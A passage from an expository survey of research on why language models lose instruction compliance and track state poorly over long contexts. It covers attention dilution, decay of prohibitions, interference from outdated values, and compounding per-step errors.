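The most common explanation for why a model breaks rules it can still recall is attention dilution. As the text grows, the model's attention is spread over more tokens, so the instruction gets a smaller share. The instruction stays in the context, and the model can still retrieve it when asked directly, but it has less and less influence on ordinary sentences.

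Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tried to measure this by having models answer prompts directly and then again after writing a chain of thought. On IFEval, the chain of thought usually lowered compliance with instructions. Llama 3 8B's compliance fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

To look for a cause, they marked the tokens in the prompt that state the constraints. If $C$ is the set of those tokens, the constraint attention at step $t$ in layer $l$ is

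$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a^{(l,t)}_j,$$

where $a^{(l,t)}_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, averaged over the several attention computations that each layer runs in parallel. Averaging $\alpha^{(l,t)}$ over the tokens of the final answer gives one value per layer, $\bar\beta^{(l)}$. The attention drop is this value without a chain minus the value with one:

$$\Delta\beta = \bar\beta_{\text{direct}} - \bar\beta_{\text{chain}}.$$

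Attention to the constraint dropped in most cases, but adding text can cause a drop by itself. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each gets 0.001. If it then writes a chain of another 1,000 tokens, each gets 0.0005, so attention to the constraint has halved even though the model treats it like any other text. However, the drop was larger on average in cases where the chain made compliance worse than in cases where it helped, especially in the early and middle layers. This fits attention dilution, but Li and colleagues plot it only for two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It is also a correlation, and a difficult prompt could cause both the lower attention and the broken constraint. A proper test would artificially raise the attention on the constraint tokens and check whether compliance recovers.

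Some of the lost compliance may also be an artefact of scoring. Li and colleagues print two examples of chains of thought that lowered the score. In one, the final answer is an Italian haiku with no commas, as the user asked, but it is marked as a failure because the chain contains commas. In the other, the user bans commas and asks the model to repeat the request before answering. The failing answer repeats one more sentence of the request than the passing answer, and that sentence contains a comma. Neither failure clearly shows that the model lost track of the ban. It is unclear how many of the other failures are like this.

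Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of each chain and the change in compliance that it brought. The correlations ranged from -0.18 to 0.15 across models, and most were close to zero. If extra tokens were the problem, longer chains should have reduced compliance more.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion for reasoning models in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 prompts, which attach one to three checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase, to maths problems from primary school to competition level. A response succeeds only if it meets every constraint. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded on 50.71% of the prompts. They report that compliance gets worse as reasoning chains get longer, and suggest that a long chain puts too much text between the instruction and the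 answer.

Difficulty may explain part of that trend, because hard problems tend to need long chains and compliance was better on the easiest problems than on the rest. But when the researchers limited the length of the chains, compliance improved and the maths got worse. Because they changed the length themselves, this is stronger evidence for an effect of length than a correlation would be.

The two results can both be true. Li and colleagues mostly studied ordinary models asked to think step by step, and compared each answer with a direct answer to the same prompt, which removes much of the effect of the prompt's difficulty. Fu and colleagues studied reasoning models, which were allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response. Differences between chains may matter only when the chains are very long. The models in both studies are more than a year old, so the 50.71% figure in particular may no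 longer hold for current systems.

### Are prohibitions more fragile than requirements?

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests a more specific claim, that long contexts weaken prohibitions but leave positive requirements intact. The test is a scripted conversation about a failing web application. At turn 2, the model reads a file with eight formatting rules. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks the report against every rule.

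Gamage tested 12 models but recorded rule-by-rule results for only four. One of those, Gemma 4 31B, followed practically every rule at every turn. For the other three, the table shows the percentage of reports that followed each rule at turn 5 and at turn 25. Each percentage is based on 30 reports.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 |
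| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points, followed by Mistral's use of code blocks. All three models mostly kept following the bans on "however" and the first person. Qwen usually left out the required closing marker at both turn 5 and turn 25. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the title makes, that compliance with some prohibitions declines in some models.

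Other results also contradict the broad version. Of the eight types of constraint in DriftBench, prohibitions were the least likely to be stretched or violated (2.5% of checks across all four conditions, against 19.8% for limits on resources). Mittal and Vasileva both found bans on words robust. How strongly a rule goes against a model's habits may matter more. Models often use bullet points in technical summaries but rarely need the word "however", so a ban on bullet points goes against their habits more.

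Gamage argues that difficulty can't explain the gap, because the study classes both the ban on bullet points and the incident-number rule as "hard". But a model can satisfy the incident-number rule by writing one short code anywhere in the report, while every line is another chance to break the ban. If reports got longer at later turns, violations of the ban would rise even if the risk per line stayed the same. Gamage acknowledges that the analysis doesn't adjust for report length.

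Gamage attributes the decay to attention dilution and tested the effect of added text by including about 10,000 tokens of cloud-computing tool descriptions in some trials. At turn 5, the descriptions lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50%, but by turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were also tested with blander padding of similar length. The padding accounted for only 38% of the extra failures seen with the tool descriptions in Gemini and none in Llama, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, and their content matters too. However, the differences behind these percentages were small, and neither model has results for individual rules.

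The requirements may instead have survived because the model was copying its own earlier replies. Each reply that begins with "STATUS:" leaves an example in the context for the model to copy in the next one. A reply that avoids bullet points leaves no such visible example, whereas a single slip leaves a bulleted list to copy. If this explanation is right, the original instruction may hardly matter in later replies.

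Gamage objects that if the models were copying earlier replies, compliance with the requirements would have been uniformly high from turn 5, and it wasn't. But there are few earlier replies to copy at turn 5, so with copying, compliance should start lower and improve later. Nemotron's results for "STATUS:" and the incident number fit that pattern. Qwen doesn't get better at including its closing marker, but copying could explain this too, since most of Qwen's earlier replies may have lacked the marker.

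Gamage concedes that the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. A longer conversation both moves the rules further away and adds more of the model's own replies. Gamage proposes replacing the earlier replies with artificial ones that follow every rule. If Mistral still used bullet points at turn 25 after 23 turns of perfect examples, its own earlier slips couldn't be the cause. The reverse test would delete "STATUS:" from all the earlier replies. If the model then stopped writing it, the examples had kept it following the rule, even if it could still recite the instruction when asked.

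## How a model updates a state, and where an update goes wrong

A running total changes after every dinner, unlike a ban on peanuts, which stays the same throughout the plan. So the model has to keep updating the total, and it can get any update wrong even if it follows every instruction.

For each update, the model has to find the current value, find the operation, apply it and write down the result. This is easier to see with swaps than with sums. For example, a user might assign the five dinners to weekdays and then ask for three swaps.

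| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | curry | soup | pasta | tacos | salad |
| Swap Monday and Wednesday | pasta | soup | curry | tacos | salad |
| Swap Wednesday and Friday | pasta | soup | salad | tacos | curry |
| Swap Tuesday and Friday | pasta | curry | salad | tacos | soup |

The third swap could fail at any of the four parts.

| Part that fails | What the model does | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
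|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the current value | takes Friday's dinner to be salad, as it was at the start | pasta | salad | salad | tacos | soup |
| Finding the operation | swaps Tuesday and Thursday | pasta | tacos | salad | soup | curry |
| Applying it | puts curry on Tuesday but also leaves it on Friday | pasta | curry | salad | tacos | curry |
| Writing the result | works out the right plan but writes the last two dinners in the wrong order | pasta | curry | salad | soup | tacos |

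Two of these plans list one dinner twice and omit another, so a reader can see that something is wrong without redoing the swaps. The other two contain all five dinners and look correct. Assigning the labels in the first column also requires knowing what caused each error. For example, the last plan would look the same if the model had made the right swap and then added an unrequested swap of Thursday and Friday.

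### What fits into one pass

If the user wants only the final plan, the model could try to work it out without writing the plans in between. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are networks with a fixed number of attention layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at the same time. A longer list of swaps therefore gives the network more tokens to process but no more layers.

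*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) builds on a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal about the limits of transformers that answer immediately. They assume that the model has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its numbers grows at most with the logarithm of the input length. They show that such a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can take majority votes and their size doesn't grow too fast.

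Extending this result to swaps requires one more assumption, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class in which circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, no transformer of this kind can track every sequence of swaps among five objects at every length. Five is the smallest number for which this holds, because rearrangements of four or fewer objects break down into simpler steps that TC⁰ circuits can handle.

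The result does not give the length at which a particular model fails. Any two neighbouring swaps have the same effect as a single rearrangement, and neighbouring rearrangements can be merged in the same way, so 128 swaps reduce to one rearrangement in seven rounds. A network with a few dozen layers might have enough depth for that, and would run out of depth only on much longer sequences. A model that fails after 20 swaps would then be failing for some other reason, such as never having learned this way of merging swaps.

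Some tasks don't allow this shortcut. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) describes programs in which an instruction can make the computer skip ahead, so whether a line runs depends on the results of earlier lines. Keiblinger conjectures that every transformer has a critical length for such tasks, which depends on its number of layers. In the experiments, transformers' accuracy dropped sharply as the programs required more steps in sequence. A one-layer recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, could handle considerably more steps.

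Most updates in ordinary text are easier than swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts updates into four levels.

| Kind of update | In code | In the dinner plan |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | a price that never changes |
| Overwrite with a new value | x = 2 | a corrected price |
| Change the existing value | x = x + 3 | the running total |
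| Use another variable's value | x, y = y, x | two swapped dinners |

On the accompanying benchmark, StateBench, the Gemini, Claude and GPT models tested did well on the first two levels. They got much worse on the other two as the sequences grew, and scored almost zero on the hardest problems. The theory doesn't fully explain these results, because it proves that an idealised transformer can handle the third level at any length if the value has finitely many settings, like a total that wraps around at 100. Real models failed at that level too. The theoretical limit is only an upper bound on what a trained model will do, and trained models sometimes fall far below it.

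### What writing the steps adds

If the model writes out the plan after each swap, each pass has to make only one update, so the network's depth no longer limits the number of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) examined this case in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists what researchers have proved about it so far.

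The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small and the model stays within TC⁰. For 1,024 swaps, that would be some multiple of ten tokens, far too few to record every plan. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This last result assumes an idealised form of attention that considers only the highest-scoring tokens.

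In most of the proofs, the transformer imitates a simple machine by writing the machine's state into the text, reading it back and carrying out the next step. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume that the model reads back the right state every time. After 100 swaps, the context contains 100 old plans that look almost identical to the current one, and attention in a real model gives some weight to all of them.

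### One current value among many old ones

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) isolated this problem with a test that involves no calculation. A model read a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer", then had to give the last value of each key. The stream had 46 keys, with their updates mixed together at random, and each key received between 3 and 400 values. At the upper end, the model read 18,400 updates, of which only 46 mattered. Psychologists use similar tests on people and call the effect proactive interference, which means that older information makes newer information harder to remember.

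Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates per key, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered it by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. Larger models declined more slowly. At 400 updates per key, the largest still had relatively high accuracy, while all but one of the mid-sized models scored zero. The size of a model's context window made no measurable difference.

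When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last update. With more updates, the models gave older values, and at the highest loads they increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the stream, which are called hallucinated states. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), a similar comparison of 39 models, found invented values in fewer than 1% of cases, so they aren't an inevitable result of interference. It also found that more than 97% of the wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty.

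Longer streams contain both more old values and more text, so Wang and Sun also ran a version with streams of constant length, varying only how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys and got less than 5% right with 46, which rules out length as the whole explanation. But because the number of old values in the stream was also constant, the drop shows that asking for more values at once makes each one harder to get right.

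Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *When Context Changes*. They changed one variable repeatedly and filled the rest of the prompt with unrelated lines, to compare prompts of equal length with and without old values. GPT-4o and several models with about 70 billion parameters made mistakes on prompts with 64 old values, but answered every prompt of the same length correctly when it had none. In a similar test of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable, and none was invented.

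### Why old values win

Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose the current value's attention score is higher than that of each of $k$ old values by the same margin $\Delta$. The attention formula then gives

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + k} = \frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

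With a margin of 2, the model picks the current value 88% of the time if there is one old value, 48% if there are eight and 10% if there are 64. The current value always has the largest single weight, but enough old values together outweigh it. To keep the probability at 50%, the margin would have to grow as $\ln k$. The probability of picking the current value falls in a nearly straight line over its middle range when plotted against the logarithm of $k$, much like the decline that Wang and Sun measured. The resemblance doesn't prove that real models fail for this reason.

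Measurements inside open models fit the explanation, though. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to identify the current value among 21 candidates. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% and 82.2%. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3% to 6%. In these cases the models had apparently kept the current value but selected an old one. (Being readable to a probe doesn't mean that the model itself uses the information.)

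To test the selection step, the researchers took failed runs of Qwen and replaced the attention keys of the old values with those from matched successful runs. This closed 49% of the gap between the scores of the wrong and the right answer, while replacing the keys of the current value made the results worse. So the errors came largely from how strongly the old values attracted attention. When the researchers redirected attention to the current value, most of the errors in which Qwen returned an old value disappeared.

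### Telling the model to ignore earlier values

Wang and Sun tried telling models which values no longer counted, by inserting instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" into the stream shortly before roughly the last third of the updates. At 100 updates per key, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The remaining errors clustered around values just before the instruction, as if the instruction had marked them as important.

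Another prompt asked the models to describe where the answer would be. They correctly said it would be at the end of the stream, but were no better at retrieving it. Reasoning before answering also didn't help in three of four comparisons between a reasoning version of a model and its ordinary version. These comparisons only went up to about 100 updates because the reasoning versions reached their output limit.

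Guo and colleagues found a related effect in dialogues. In one, the user prefers to learn visually, switches to reading, and later remarks that "visual" is no longer current. When asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". Moving such a remark closer to the question, without rewording any message, raised the share of answers that gave the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position.

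Inserting a fake exchange in the middle of the stream did help in Wang and Sun's test. The user asked for all the current values, an invented reply supplied some, and the user then announced a new task with the remaining updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it normally did at 30 to 45. However, the model then treats everything before the exchange as part of a finished task, including facts it may need later.

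### Newer models

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025. Guo and colleagues tested newer models and found that some of them handle simple overwriting correctly. When one variable had 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even after brief reasoning, but GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. This test asks for one value, whereas Wang and Sun asked for up to 46, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 and the Gemini model would pass the older test.

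Models still make errors when the history is more complicated. Guo and colleagues wrote operational logs with 2,048 handoffs among 16 slots. Each handoff passes items around a group of slots, like the dinner swap on a larger scale. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right current contents in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus hit the output limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given the finished state instead of the log, so their difficulty was in working out the state from the log.

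In another version, a handoff took effect only once it was confirmed on a later line. In one log, a move was announced at line 876 and confirmed at line 1007, and Opus named the wrong parcel for one of the slots. It answered 12 of 17 such logs correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the effect of each line was written out directly. Splitting an operation between two distant lines probably makes it harder to find, but the difference is only four answers out of 17.

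### When the model invents the next command

Wang and Sun's test isolates the search for the current value, and *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) comes close to isolating the search for the operation. A code world model is a language model trained to simulate a program line by line. It writes the next command to run, then the values of all the variables, and repeats. Because it writes the whole state after each command, it never has to carry out more than one update before writing the result.

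The test programs rearrange the values of five variables between 8 and 128 times. The prompt contains the program, so the model only has to copy the right line and work out its effect. Its accuracy still collapsed beyond 64 steps. In the failures Rahmani examined, the model had typically written a command that was not the next one in the program. It often applied that command correctly, but from then on it was simulating a different program.

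Rahmani then supplied the correct command at every step, so the model had to predict only the new values. Accuracy at 128 steps was now 90%. If any wrong update makes the final result wrong, that corresponds to about one wrong update in 1,200, since $0.9^{1/128} \approx 0.9992$. The model could apply rearrangements very reliably when it was given the correct one at each step.

Rahmani identified the typical failure by inspection and doesn't report how often it occurred. Supplying each command also keeps the model at the right place in the program, so the experiment can't distinguish invented commands from skipped or repeated ones. Losing its place may be a better description of the failure, since the program is a list of 128 lines that all look alike. Rahmani also claims reliable tracking for "hundreds of steps", although the test stopped at 128. GPT-5's performance declined on the same programs,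 but Rahmani reports results with supplied commands only for the code world model.

In one setting, the same study found that applying the operation was the weak part. Rahmani tested 15 functions that change strings of text, for example by joining or rotating them. The model handled each function correctly at least 90% of the time on its own, with an average of 95.3%. If errors were independent, it should have got about 79% of five-function chains right, but it got only 25%. With numbers, lists and other types of data, it got every chain of five right, though there were only ten programs per type.

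Rahmani attributes the difference to how the text is split into tokens. The separator "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but in the string "a-.-.b" the same characters end up in other tokens, so the model fails to match the separator. Each function can produce a string that splits into unfamiliar tokens, which makes the next function harder to apply.

### Long procedures that a program can check

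These tests use artificial streams and programs. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, which require up to about 8,000 tokens of output. The prompt spells out a procedure in which every step has exactly one correct result, so a program can grade the output. The six tasks include copying data from a web page into a table, translating pseudocode into code and planning a trip.

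Two of the tasks are close to pure state tracking. In one, the model follows a route through a list of connections in which each city on the route leads to exactly one other. In the other, it reads a story in which people move objects between rooms, and after each event it records where one person believes an object is. That belief changes only if the person can see the move. In both tasks, a trace passes only if all of it is correct. The table gives the percentage of traces that passed for the two strongest models in the study.

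| Task and model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route, GPT-4o | 98 | 77 | 34 |
| Route, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97 | 96 | 81 |
| Beliefs, GPT-4o | 100 | 77 | 0 |
| Beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 71 | 28 |

These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. As with the peanut-free plans, longer traces would fail more often even if the error rate per entry stayed constant. Gemini's results on these two tasks roughly fit a constant error rate, but most other results fell faster than they would at a constant rate.

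Ye and colleagues examined this more closely by dividing the 8,000-token traces into quarters and giving models the correct text up to the start of each one. Models still did worse in the later quarters. Mistakes from earlier quarters can't have caused this, because the context contained none. But the later quarters came after more text and more old states, and Wang and Sun's models also struggled under those conditions.

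Ye and colleagues also read 20 of GPT-4o's errors in each of three tasks at the longest setting. In the belief task, 19 were wrong conclusions about how people or objects had moved, based on events far back in the text. The researchers call these reasoning errors, but a model that overlooked the relevant event would produce the same line. In the trip planning task, 10 errors involved direct flights that didn't exist, and 8 came from updating the plan incorrectly or missing an option. When copying data from web pages, the model most often skipped rows (8 cases) or invented details (7).

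For trip planning and one other search task, the program grades only the final solution, so a trace can still pass if it contains an invented flight in a branch the model later abandoned.

### What a wrong total leaves open

A failure in any of the four parts could explain why the running total after the third dinner was 33 dollars instead of 35. The model may have used 19 as the previous total instead of 21, though 19 appears nowhere in the plan. It may have added 12 dollars, the price of the first dinner, instead of 14. It may have added the right numbers incorrectly, or computed 35 but written 33.

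These explanations make different predictions. If the model can't add 21 and 14, it should also fail when that sum is the whole prompt. If it added the first dinner's price instead of the third's, lowering the first price from 12 to 10 dollars should leave the third total 4 dollars short instead of 2. Without such a test, the total of 33 only shows that something went wrong by the third dinner.

In the experiments that tested finding an item and using it separately, models usually had more trouble finding the right one among many similar items. Models reading key-value streams picked the wrong value even with nothing to calculate, and the code world model lost track of commands but applied them well when they were supplied. The clearest exception was its trouble with strings. The newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, could read a finished state, but when they named a wrong parcel,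 we can't tell whether they missed a handoff, misapplied one or started from an outdated position. Giving them the correct handoff at each step and asking only for the new contents, as Rahmani did with commands, would narrow down the cause.

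## How state errors build up over many steps

The calculation for the peanut ban also applies to a running total. If a model gets each update right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, its chance of making $t$ updates without a mistake is $p^t$. Solving for the length at which that chance has fallen to $s$ gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps until the chance falls to 80% | Steps until it falls to 50% |
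|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and about ten times the task length. A test of single steps would hardly show the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete.

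The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that steps are independent, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The assumption about recovery fails in the dinner plan, where the total was wrong after the third dinner and right again after the fourth. Finding out whether accuracy stays constant requires an experiment.

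### Scoring a step and scoring a task

Suppose two models both write 33 instead of 35 after the third dinner. Model A adds the remaining prices to 33, while model B goes back to the correct total.

| Dinner | Price | True total | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 14 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| 4 | 11 | 46 | 44 | 46 |
| 5 | 8 | 54 | 52 | 54 |

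Step accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues define it, checks each update against the total the model last wrote, even if that total was wrong. Model A gets four of its five updates right. Model B ends on the correct total but gets only three right, because it adds 33 and 11 to get 46. Task accuracy requires that the model has made no mistakes so far, so both models fail it from the third dinner on. A model's horizon length is the first step at which its task accuracy, averaged over many runs, drops below a threshold.

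### A running sum with nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). Their test supplies the plan and all the knowledge it requires. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from -99 to 99. Each turn, the user names words and the model reports the running total of their values. In the sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" -31, so the first answer is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (-64) and "cable" (-32), bring the total to -39.

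In the main experiment, the user named one word per turn, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause that drop, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate does not hold here.

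Some of the recorded mistakes were not state errors. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote its working between the answer tags, as in "39 + 51 = 90", which the test forbids and counts as wrong. Sinha and colleagues report a format failure rate of around a tenth for most models, which they consider low. That rate matters in a test where one mistake ends the run, but it is too low to explain the collapse.

Models were almost perfect over long conversations when they only had to look up a word's value or only had to add two given numbers. When the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep a running sum, it did much better than on the full task but still got slowly worse. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from managing the state. But looking up values must add to the difficulty, since models did better when they didn't have to do it.

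### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

As a conversation goes on, the context gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They then measured how often the model got the update at turn 100 right. A wrong sum at turn 99 doesn't by itself make turn 100 wrong, because the model only has to add the new value correctly to the previous sum.

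With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone hurt their performance. Three very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect, so greater size removed this effect, at least up to 100 turns. But even these models got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

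Their explanation is that a language model learns to write the most likely continuation of a text, and after a page of wrong sums another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The same tendency lets models pick up a task from a few worked examples. The experiment shows that errors in the history do harm, but it doesn't test this explanation. Sums that don't match the words could also do harm by making it unclear which number to build on.

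Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to work toward the right answer. Another possible reason is that the program deletes their old chains between turns, which may lead them to handle each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read the chains and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

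A model that ignores its earlier sums has to add up all the words again. If these models did that, they avoided the problem by recomputing the state, which takes more work at every turn, rather than by getting better at carrying it forward. Their scores would also be harder to compare with those of ordinary models, because the score for a single update is designed for a model that builds on its last answer.

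Writing out steps was not enough to prevent self-conditioning. Ordinary Gemma 3 models that used a chain of thought still got worse when the history contained more errors. Asking models to re-check their previous sum before each update helped Gemma at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from re-checking, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

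Removing the history worked better. When Gemma 3 12B could see only the most recent turns, it kept its sums correct for longer, and the improvement grew as the window got shorter. A shorter window contains both less text and fewer mistakes, so this result doesn't show which mattered more. The method also works only because the next turn needs nothing beyond the latest sum and the dictionary. In a dinner plan, it would keep the running total but could delete the ban on peanuts. Compaction also has to keep the information that later steps need.

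### Long sums in a single answer

In another test, the user listed many words at once and the model reported only their final sum. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach that accuracy on lists of more than six words. Reasoning models handled much longer lists. The last column of the table gives the constant error rate that would produce each length.

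| Model | Words at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's list is five times as long as Claude's, although the equivalent error rates differ by only 0.04 percentage points. The test checks only the final sum, not each step, so these rates leave out mistakes that the model corrects or that later mistakes cancel. The lengths are also rough, because each of these models was tested on only 20 to 50 lists. Newer models may do better.

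Adding a list of numbers is also easier than most long tasks, because the model can add them in any order or split them into groups and doesn't have to carry one total through 2,176 updates. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which models multiplied 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Models that answered directly failed to multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again substantially increased the length of the task they could complete.

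### Failing to plan and failing to execute

These results were part of a dispute in 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models eventually fail as puzzles get longer, and took this as a sign that the models only appear to reason. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models in those experiments followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, so they think the models knew the plan but failed to execute it.

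The Tower of Hanoi shows how that could happen. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of discs, but $n$ discs take at least $2^n - 1$ moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish eight discs (255 moves) without a mistake in 77% of attempts. With ten discs (1,023 moves) that falls to 36%, and with twelve (4,095 moves) to 2%. The model's knowledge of the method and its error rate per move are the same throughout, but someone who saw only the final results might conclude that it stops being able to reason at around eleven discs.

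The reply shows that execution errors could produce such a collapse, but not that they did, because a model can make a hundred correct moves without knowing how to continue, and the running-sum test doesn't involve planning. An experimenter could test execution and planning separately within one puzzle. The execution test would give the model each correct move and ask only for the new position, while the planning test would give it the correct position and ask only for the next move.

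### Puzzles that need a plan as well

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from puzzles that involve both. (This is a different Guo from the one who studied outdated values.) Their main test, PermutationProbe, gives the model 8, 12 or 16 items in one order and asks it to reach another order by swapping neighbours. The model has to choose the swaps itself and write down the order after each one. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60.

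A program then applies the model's swaps to the starting order and checks whether they lead to the target. It ignores the intermediate orders the model wrote, so a solution can pass even if some of these states are wrong. To check the states, Guo and colleagues look for the first one that differs from what the model's own swaps produce. This is the first error step for this kind of task.

In one published example, the model had the order 1 3 4 2 5 and chose to swap the second and third items. It wrote 1 4 2 3 5, but the result should have been 1 4 3 2 5. It then swapped the third and fourth items correctly in the order it had written, and got 1 4 3 2 5. Because of the earlier mistake, this was also wrong, and the order should have been 1 4 2 3 5.

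Guo and colleagues also measure how far the claimed states as a whole have drifted from the true ones. They divide the number of states that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\,\text{true} \cap \text{claimed}\,|}{|\,\text{true} \cup \text{claimed}\,|}.$$

The average overlap was 0.83 at depth 5, 0.45 at depth 20 and 0.04 at depth 50. The measure compares sets, so it ignores the order of the states. In the example above, the model's last two states are the true ones in reverse, so the overlap is 1 even though both states are in the wrong position. A falling overlap also doesn't prove that the error rate rises. One early mistake usually makes most later states wrong, so overlap would fall with depth even if the error rate were constant.

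### An error rate that rises with each step

The evidence for a rising rate comes from the success rates. Guo and colleagues assume that the chance of an error at step $i$ is

$$\epsilon(i) = e_0 + \frac{g}{L}\, i,$$

where $e_0$ is a base rate and $g/L$ is the amount by which the rate goes up per step. The chance of $m$ steps without an error is the product of all the factors $1 - \epsilon(i)$. Because $1 - x$ is never larger than $e^{-x}$, and the numbers from 1 to $m$ add up to $m(m+1)/2$, that chance can't exceed

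$$\exp\left(-m e_0 - \frac{g\,m(m+1)}{2L}\right).$$

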